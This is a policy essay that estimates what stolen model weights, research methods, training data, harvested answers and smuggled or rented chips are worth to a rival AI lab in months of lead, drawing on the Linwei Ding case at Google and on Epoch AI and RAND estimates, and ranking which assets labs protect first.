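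A reasoning model does better on hard problems when it writes more before answering, and each extra token takes compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that this need for compute could make weights less worth stealing. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in compute per answer improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. If labs stopped increasing training compute at about GPT-4's level and instead let models use 100 times as much compute on each answer, performance would improve about as much as it would with 25 times as much pre-training.

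A thief would still have to pay for the longer answers every time to get that improvement. It would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $1.2 million to match three years later.

How much this matters depends on how many questions the thief wants to ask. Ord gives rough figures for a GPT-4-level model, with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Using those, the cost of running the stolen model compares with the cost of training it as follows:

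| Questions asked | 1,000 tokens per answer | 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 100% | 100 times as much |

(Ord leaves out the fact that training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model does, so the true shares are about a third of these.)

Ord's argument is therefore strongest for a thief that wants to serve millions of customers. A state that wanted answers to a million hard research or hacking questions would still avoid nearly all the cost of having the model.

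It also depends on training compute levelling off, which doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. A stolen frontier model therefore saves a rival more than one did in 2023. The evidence for the past year is weaker, because Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known a year after the model's July 2025 release. Training runs may have grown more slowly since then, or companies may be disclosing less about them.

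Ord is right that the compute used to run a model now matters a lot. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models write intermediate steps produced particularly large gains in maths, software engineering and science. But labs had to train models to use those steps well, and a rival who stole the weights would get the results of that training.

Ord also considers the possibility that labs will use long, compute-intensive reasoning during training and teach a new model to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict the result of the search, and repeated the process over 4.9 million games. With search, the finished program reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human. The network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Someone who stole only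 the network would have had a professional-level player that took very little computation to run, and could have added a search program to make it much stronger. If labs train language models in a similar way, more of the value will be in the weights.

### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

The simplest case is a rival that only runs the stolen model and always trails the frontier by the same number of months. Its lead over its own best model on the first day of use is:

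lead = usual lag + months stolen before release − months needed to get the model running

From then on, the lead shrinks by a month every month. The table assumes that the rival takes two months to get the model running, which is a guess. It also converts the lead into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the frontier's pace of 14 points a year:

| Usual lag | When the rival steals the model | Lead on first day of use | ECI points |
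|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | At release | 2 months | 2.3 |
| 7 months | At release | 5 months | 5.8 |
| 4 months | 3 months before release | 5 months | 5.8 |
| 7 months | 3 months before release | 8 months | 9.3 |

For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart. The total advantage from a lead grows faster than its length, because a longer lead starts out larger and also takes longer to disappear. Over the whole period, a five-month lead gives about six times as much advantage as a two-month lead. A rival four months behind would therefore gain little from a released model, and with a delay of two more months it would gain nothing.

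Free models can make a theft pointless even sooner. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open model, matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. By then, anyone who had stolen Opus 4.8 for that kind of work could have downloaded a comparable model.

The example understates the gain for a rival that keeps training the stolen model or uses it to train its own next model, because some of the advantage will then last beyond the date in the table. The rival would still need good post-training methods of its own, and the original developer would keep improving its models.

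### RAND's case and later assessments

RAND's 2024 argument was partly about what is practical to protect. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and one person can remember it. Training data often comes from public sources or outside suppliers, so a lab can't fully control it. Weights are a very large file that few people need to copy. These are good reasons to protect weights first, but they don't show that weights are worth more to a rival than other assets.

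The 2024 case was also about future models. Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that these were the main concern, and he thought models could plausibly become very important to national security within two years. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* similarly argues that the real danger is the theft of models that labs use only internally. The table supports that focus, since stealing a model three months before release more than doubles the lead of a rival four months behind.

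A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), agrees that a stolen model is useful immediately, with no further research. But it says that a stolen training method can improve several generations of models, and that some methods may in certain respects be more valuable than any single model. A stolen method helps only a rival with the compute, data and engineers to use it, while stolen weights also help a rival that couldn't train a frontier model.

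Security experts still rank the protection of weights highly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and other fields what mattered most. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first. Hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof device for storing weights came eighth. None of these three was among the six most cost-effective measures. The rankings aren't fully independent of RAND's earlier case, because Nevo helped write all three studies, and some of the other authors work for companies that sell AI security.

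As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's current frontier weights. RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing news stories about Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The Llama leak soon lost most of its importance because Meta made the next version free to download in July 2023. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of collecting American models' answers, not of taking their weights. But a successful theft might never become public. Banerjee points out that a state caught with a stolen American model would face diplomatic consequences, so it would have good reason to keep quiet.

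## What are stolen research methods worth?

Stealing a leading lab's unpublished methods would probably save a well-equipped rival two to three months if the rival would otherwise have learned them within half a year, and three to six months if they would have stayed secret for a full year. The rival could use them in every model it trained afterwards. But ideas pass quickly between labs without theft, and the best-documented theft of AI files seems to have helped the thief little.

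### Why one page can be worth more than an archive

Some algorithmic insights are changes to a model's design. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, splits parts of the network into many blocks and passes each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other researchers' results, that this roughly halves the training compute needed.

Other insights are training recipes. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, is a good example because its central idea fits on one line. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each task, so that the software could tell a good attempt from an average one. With GRPO, the model attempts the task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the others:

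advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely. A competitor who understood this line could do without the second network. (Nobody had to steal it, because DeepSeek published it.)

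A research insight can be a single number. The Chinchilla scaling law implies that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas an earlier law implied using bigger models and less text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the Chinchilla ratio cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for a training run of typical size among notable models in 2023, assuming developers had been following the earlier law. By the conversion formula, 3.7× corresponds to four to six months.

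A list of failed experiments can also be short. If a lab tests 20 changes to its training recipe and three work, a rival with the results can skip the 17 that failed. It would still want to test the other three on its own models.

A leading lab's records are most useful to a rival when a method behaves differently at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a major improvement may look modest in a small experiment, and that some methods might even look harmful. A rival that could afford only small tests might reject such a method. The leading lab's notes from a large run would prevent that mistake.

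### How fast do methods improve?

Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, based on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000, or about 2.8× a year. But the developers with the most compute also tended to have the best methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would leave about 2× a year.

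Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total gain from its parts. They took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, gave 21.7×, but the measured gain from all of them at once was only 7.9×. A rival adding stolen tricks to a recipe that already works should therefore expect a smaller gain than multiplying the individual gains would give.

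They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, and extrapolated the results to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of text and model size | 3.7× |
| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year |

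Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the Chinchilla law in 2022, so most of the progress in this reconstruction came from public papers. Labs are more secretive now, so the next change of that size might not appear in a paper for some time.

The same results suggest that a rival with less compute gains less from some stolen methods. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% for each 4.1-fold rise in compute. At that rate, the advantage would be less than half as large for a rival with a tenth of the frontier's compute. But most of the newer changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped small and large models about equally.

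The study covers the period up to 2023, before reasoning models. It cites an Epoch estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Anson Ho more recently guessed that methods and data together yield gains of 10× a year, much higher than the historical rates, but his guess is very uncertain.

A compute multiplier also misses some useful methods. Flash Attention, for example, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. Other methods mainly stop large runs from failing partway through.

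### What is a private lead worth in months?

Suppose methods improve by a factor *a* every year, and a thief takes everything a lab has discovered in the past *y* years. If the rival had none of these discoveries, its multiplier would be a^y. The conversion formula then gives:

months gained = 12 × y × ln(a) / ln(g)

Since *g* includes the growth from methods, data and compute, ln(a)/ln(g) is the share of progress that comes from methods. If methods accounted for all progress, a one-year lead in methods would be worth a full year of overall progress.

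At *g* = 12, methods and data together improve threefold a year, and at *g* = 50 they improve tenfold. Public training data has improved by about 1.5 times a year, so dividing by 1.5 leaves 2× and 6.7× for methods alone:

| Length of the private lead | Multiplier, g = 12 | Months gained | Multiplier, g = 50 | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2× | 0.8 | 1.6× | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.4× | 1.7 | 2.6× | 2.9 |
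| 1 year | 2× | 3.3 | 6.7× | 5.8 |
| 2 years | 4× | 6.7 | 44× | 11.6 |

With the lower rate of 2.1× a year from Gundlach and colleagues, and compute growing 4.1-fold, a one-year lead is worth about four months.

These figures are probably too high for a rival with good researchers, who will have made some of the same discoveries themselves. They are also too high if the rival can't use everything in the files.

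### How quickly do ideas spread anyway?

The length of the lead matters more than the exact rate of progress, and the best evidence on it comes from two breakthroughs that rivals copied quickly. One was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team had a fairly close equivalent, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations, which DeepMind published on the same day RoseTTAFold came out. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Stolen files would have saved the team up to seven months of work and perhaps closed the remaining gap in accuracy.

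Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train. Ho also reports hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so a thief inside the company could have gained a longer lead than these dates suggest.

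Ideas spread through papers, gossip and researchers changing jobs. Simply knowing that something is possible also helps. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could get much better at maths by thinking for longer, other labs could assign people and chips to the problem with much less fear that the effort would be wasted.

However, both examples are famous successes that their owners announced. Labs don't announce small improvements, such as a slightly better way to set the learning rate or to stop a model from cheating on its practice tasks. Rivals may take much longer to discover a hundred of these. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a major breakthrough stays private, but some of a lab's other methods could easily stay private for a year or more.

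### Can copying make up for a tenth of the compute?

Epoch AI doubts that stolen methods would let a rival catch up. Even if a rival understood a new model's methods on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Ideas also flow in both directions. Leading labs read DeepSeek's papers and hire researchers from universities and smaller companies. If both sides gain equally from an idea, the tenfold gap in compute remains.

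The point about ideas flowing both ways is weaker when the rival steals them, because the rival gains the leader's methods without giving up its own. But the calculations still support Epoch AI's conclusion. At the rates behind the table, stolen methods would have to be 1.2 years ahead of the rival's at *g* = 50, or 3.3 years ahead at *g* = 12, to be worth as much as having ten times the compute. Leads that long seem unlikely, because rivals' models trail by only a few months.

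### The theft of Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Copying the material this way removed the labels that Google's security software looked for. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

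The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). So they were mainly about building and running the machines that train models. The case is weaker evidence of the value of methods for training a better model on those machines.

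Ding later founded a company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. In one of his slides, he offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. According to The Wire China, he got into a startup programme that normally invested $300,000 for 7% of a company, and he lined up several possible partners. Earlier in 2023, he and a previous business partner had pitched three well-known investment firms, none of which invested. One firm said the pitch left out too many technical details to judge whether the plan would work.

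Prosecutors at the trial said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents at issue. The defence also pointed out that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents.

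Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. Chinese companies therefore appear to have gained almost nothing. But Google caught Ding about a month after he presented Zhisuan to investors, when the startup had two full-time employees. A large company with its own chip designers might have got much more from the same 14,000 pages.

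A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but let the seven trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US government later sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the theft (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

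In an older case, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, also left the company and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft and received 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The court ordered restitution of $756,499. Restitution compensates the victim for its losses, so neither case's figure is a good measure of what a rival could have gained.

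### What the files leave out

In August 2022, Ding's future business partner asked whether confidentiality rules covered what Ding knew about Google's internal library. Ding replied that they covered the documents, but not what someone still knew after leaving the job. He was only partly right, because trade secret law can also cover what an employee has memorized. But employees can legally take their general skill and experience to a new job.

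Some of this know-how is hard to write down. In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to train larger Transformers with SGD, an older training method, once they increased the number of examples processed at each step. But another study found that SGD did nearly as well as the newer method, Adam, with the right settings. Someone who knew about SGD but not those settings could easily conclude that it didn't work. Stolen code would include the settings, but perhaps not the reasons for them, which the rival would need when its own model or chips required different settings.

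Know-how can also be tied to one company's tools. A recruiter told Ding that an employer was worried Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google builds most of its own infrastructure. A thief with Google's documents would face a similar problem, since many of the instructions would refer to systems that only Google has.

The most direct way to get know-how is to hire the people who have it, and the leading labs can do that more easily. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the US. A Chinese lab may therefore have more reason to steal documents but fewer people who can explain them.

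### Do stolen secrets compound?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the much stronger claim in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that guarding their algorithmic secrets could give American labs an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By the essays' estimate, methods improve roughly threefold a year, so an advantage that large would take two to four years to build up. The claim therefore depends on the secrets lasting for years, but rivals reproduced o1 within months.

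In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say they think the government-led race Aschenbrenner envisaged would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They count keeping a lead over other countries among its main difficulties. Their objection is to the race, so it doesn't settle how much the secrets are worth.

A good method improves every later model, as RAND's report on algorithmic insights stresses, but the gain doesn't automatically grow with each one. Suppose a stolen method triples a rival's effective compute, and the rival would have found it on its own six months later. The theft helps every model trained in those six months. After that, the rival would have had the method anyway, and the method would still multiply its effective compute by 3, not 9.

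The gain lasts longer if the rival uses its improved models to discover further methods, which matters more as AI does a growing share of AI research. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but is very unsure. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times.

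If the leading lab is moving twice as fast as a rival, six months of its secrets could save the rival more time than the table shows. The table's range of 1.7 to 2.9 months is measured at the frontier's pace. At half that pace, the rival would need 3.3 to 5.8 months to make the same progress.

METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying AI R&D acceleration there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. Anthropic says in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are some evidence that a few facts in a report can help a competitor, even without any code or weights. They don't show how much those facts would help, because a company loses little by withholding information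 that might be useless to others.

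## Can a rival use what it steals without more computing power?

A rival can train on harvested answers or run a stolen model with few chips by frontier standards, but stolen text, practice tasks and methods are of little use without a large training run. A rival can also get compute illicitly. Smuggled and rented chips have probably about doubled the compute available to Chinese developers, a gain worth two to four months.

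### How short of compute are rivals?

Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match them in peak 8-bit operations per second. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

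China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

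A theft usually helps one company, so the gap between companies matters more than the gap between countries. As noted earlier, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to investor meeting minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In the minutes, founder Liang Wenfeng attributes every difference between DeepSeek and American labs, including talent and model quality, to compute.

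DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money has a reason to say that the company lacks only money for chips. But the minutes' figures for compute and lag are roughly consistent with each other. According to the minutes, DeepSeek uses about a twentieth of the leading labs' compute and trails them by 12 to 18 months. The conversion formula gives a lag of 14 months at *g* = 12, or 9 months at *g* = 50, from that difference in compute alone.

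### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers mostly buy these chips rather than steal them, then ship them to China in violation of US export controls. Reselling them inside China is legal.

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed it on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived.

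Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. One adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one handles. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both involve a lot of guesswork. The first assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the true share could be from 10% to 80%.

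Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use chips outside China. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that this was legal in May 2026, even when the chips were in the United States. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent had a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia.

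Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents from the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything King thinks is available to rent worldwide, and the true number is probably near the lower one. King reports that ChinaTalk's analysts estimate about 1 million, enough to raise China's compute by at least 80%. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute.

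The same company may both rent chips to Chinese firms and smuggle them into China. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm, rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, and US authorities are investigating whether it smuggled chips into China.

Renting chips may soon become harder. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to bypass the limits on hardware. Chip exporters and data centres must now check who owns or controls their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,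 Thailand and Brazil. But the rule works through export controls, so it probably doesn't cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. Tan describes a bill that would cover them and had passed the House by May.

These chips can be valued in months, like any other asset. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so the legal total was about 1.2 million. Adding the other chips to that total gives:

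| Added to 1.2 million legal H100-equivalents | Increase in compute | Months gained, g = 12 | Months gained, g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, low estimate (290,000) | 1.24× | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled chips, central estimate (660,000) | 1.55× | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Smuggled chips, high estimate (1.6 million) | 2.33× | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Central estimate plus 670,000 rented chips | 2.11× | 3.6 | 2.3 |

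The table treats China as a single developer, although its chips belong to many companies, which use them much of the time to serve customers. A single lab could gain more. If DeepSeek obtained another 20,000 chips, it would double its compute and gain two to three months.

### What the rival still has to run

A rival benefits from stolen text only by training a model on it. The next table shows how long two training runs would take on different sets of chips. The estimates assume that training achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and that each Blackwell equals 2.5 H100s, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures.

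| Chips | H100-equivalents | Run the size of DeepSeek-R1's (4 × 10^24 FLOP) | Run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's rented Blackwells | 5,800 | 20 days | 7 years |
| DeepSeek's reported total | 20,000 | 6 days | 2 years |
| Tencent's rented B200s | 38,000 | 3 days | 13 months |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 1 day | 6 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 2 hours | 12 days |

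A company with DeepSeek's reported chips could therefore steal a leading lab's entire training corpus and still lack the computing power to train on it at the scale of Grok 4. For a much smaller training run, the company could probably collect all the text it needed for free.

Training on practice tasks takes less compute than this, but still a lot. Mechanize estimates $2,400 in compute per task, which is 1,200 chip-hours at $2 an hour. At that rate, training on 10,000 stolen tasks would take all of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips for 25 days. The rival also can't hand the trial and error in this training to another company's model.

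A rival has to spend compute testing a stolen method on its own models before risking a large run on it. But a stolen record of failed experiments could free up a lot of chips, since Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Suppose a rival uses 70% of its compute for experiments and 30% for its final run, and stolen records let it skip half the experiments. The final run could then use 65% of the compute, or 2.2 times as much, which is worth 3.7 months at *g* = 12 or 2.4 at *g* = 50. The real saving is probably smaller, since another lab's failed experiments won't match the ones the rival was planning.

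A rival needs fewer chips to get some use from stolen weights than from anything else it could steal. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, and a few more would provide working space. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, 1,000 chips could generate about 43 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for a state's hackers or researchers. A company serving hundreds of millions of users would need far more chips, especially if, as Ord stresses, the model has to generate a lot of reasoning before answering.

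### Why the same theft is worth more to a rival with more chips

Capability depends roughly on effective compute, so a stolen method that multiplies effective compute adds more for a rival that already has more compute. Suppose two rivals steal a method that doubles their effective compute. The first goes from 1 unit to 2, while the second goes from 10 to 20, a gain ten times as large. If some new ability appears only at 15 units, only the second rival gains it from the theft.

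Both rivals gain the same number of months (3.3 at *g* = 12) because the conversion formula uses only the ratio. Months are the better measure for a rival trying to match abilities that others already have, while the absolute gain matters more in a race to build something nobody has built yet. In that race, another leading American lab could gain the most from theft because it has the chips to use a stolen method immediately, though it is also the most likely to have found the method already.

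Stealing a method also leaves the difference in compute intact. Suppose a method doubles effective compute, and the leader has the method and 10 units of compute while a rival has 1 unit. The leader's effective compute is 20 and the rival's is 1. After the theft the rival's rises to 2, and the leader still has ten times as much. To close the rest of the gap, the rival needs more chips or a method that the leader doesn't have. But the stolen method makes extra chips more useful, since each one now does the work of two.

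### Are harvested answers borrowed compute?

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and thinks accessing American models is much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips. CNAS similarly argues that harvesting models' answers frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses.

For the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax, the borrowed compute was small. Lambert's upper estimate is 400 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter, and again assuming that the American model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating them took:

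2 × (100 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 2% of R1's training compute. At training efficiency, 20,000 chips could do the work in about three hours.

The true figure could be much higher. If the chips ran at a tenth of that efficiency while generating text, the same work would take 28 hours. The parameter count could also be too low, since Liang reportedly said the largest models use about 800 billion parameters per token. That would raise the total to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of R1's training compute. Labs also discard much of what a model generates. Lambert says Olmo 3's developers used millions of chip-hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to make synthetic data. By comparison, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 560,000 chip-hours even at the lower efficiency.

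The calculation also leaves out what it took to create the American model. A rival with plenty of spare chips couldn't generate the same answers, because it doesn't have the model that writes them. If distillation triples a lab's effective compute, as Epoch AI's several-fold guess allows, a lab that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP gets the result of using 12 × 10^24. The extra 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 100 times the compute used to generate the answers. So the rival benefits mostly from the training that went into the American model, and very little from the chip time. Lambert's description fits better when the rival could run an equally good free model itself, because then chip time is what it saves.

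Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, thinks the benefit is large. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes Chhabra as saying that the American lead is six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. If we take the middle of each range, distillation would have saved Chinese labs about 7.5 months. That implies a multiplier of 4.7 at *g* = 12, which fits Epoch AI's guess, or about 11.5 at *g* = 50, which exceeds it. But nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without distillation, and Anthropic has a policy interest in the answer.

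Training on harvested output takes little compute. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so training a model like it on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about three hours on DeepSeek's reported chips. CNAS wants tighter chip controls partly to limit how much harvested output Chinese labs can train on, but the controls would do much more to limit the reinforcement learning that follows this training, the size of the model a rival starts with and the number of customers it can serve.

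## Which assets should a lab protect first?

A lab that wants to keep its lead should first protect the weights of its unreleased models, and then its research methods, including its recipes for filtering text. Most of the lab's data is worth much less to a rival. This order depends on the rival. The leading labs' published security commitments cover weights in far more detail than methods.

### The assets compared

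The gains in the table are for a rival assumed to be four to seven months behind the frontier. Nobody has measured any of them at frontier scale. "Inferred" means the figure is based on smaller experiments, prices or measured lags, and "guessed" means a main input is an assumption.

| Asset | Months gained | Basis | Rival's cost of replacing it | How fast it goes stale | Size | What else the thief needs |
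|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights, stolen three months early | 5–8 | Inferred, with a guessed set-up time | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Lead shrinks by a month each month | 2 TB per trillion parameters | About 30 chips per copy, plus software to run it |
| Released weights | 2–5 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Research methods | 2–6 | Inferred | Years of experiments | Six months to a year or more | One sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Engineers, data and a training run |
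| Filtering recipe | 1–5 | Inferred | Many small test runs | One to two years | A short document | Web text and a training run |
| Harvested answers and reasoning traces | 1–3 | Inferred | Chip time to run the best free model | About three months | 1–20 TB | A good base model and a few chips |
| Expert tasks and environments | 0.2–2 | Inferred from prices | $200–$2,000 per task | When the rival's model masters them | Probably gigabytes | About $2,400 of compute per task |
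| Raw corpus | 0–2.4 | Inferred | Low, as most text is free | Slowly | 60 TB for 15 trillion tokens | A very large training run |
| User records | Under half a month | Guessed | Low for a company with its own users | Slowly | 12 GB for 150 million credit records, more for chats | A way to turn sessions into tasks |

The months gained aren't all of the same kind, because the lead from stolen weights shrinks, while a better method improves every model the rival trains until the rival would have found the method anyway. The rows also overlap, so their gains can't be added together. For example, a thief with the weights can generate as many answers and reasoning traces as its chips allow, and a filtering recipe is itself a research method.

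An asset's size is a poor guide to its value. The raw corpus is the largest item but one of the least useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said an idea as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The size of the weights also protects them less than it seems to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes compressing them more than sixteenfold.

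Attackers have already stolen methods. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

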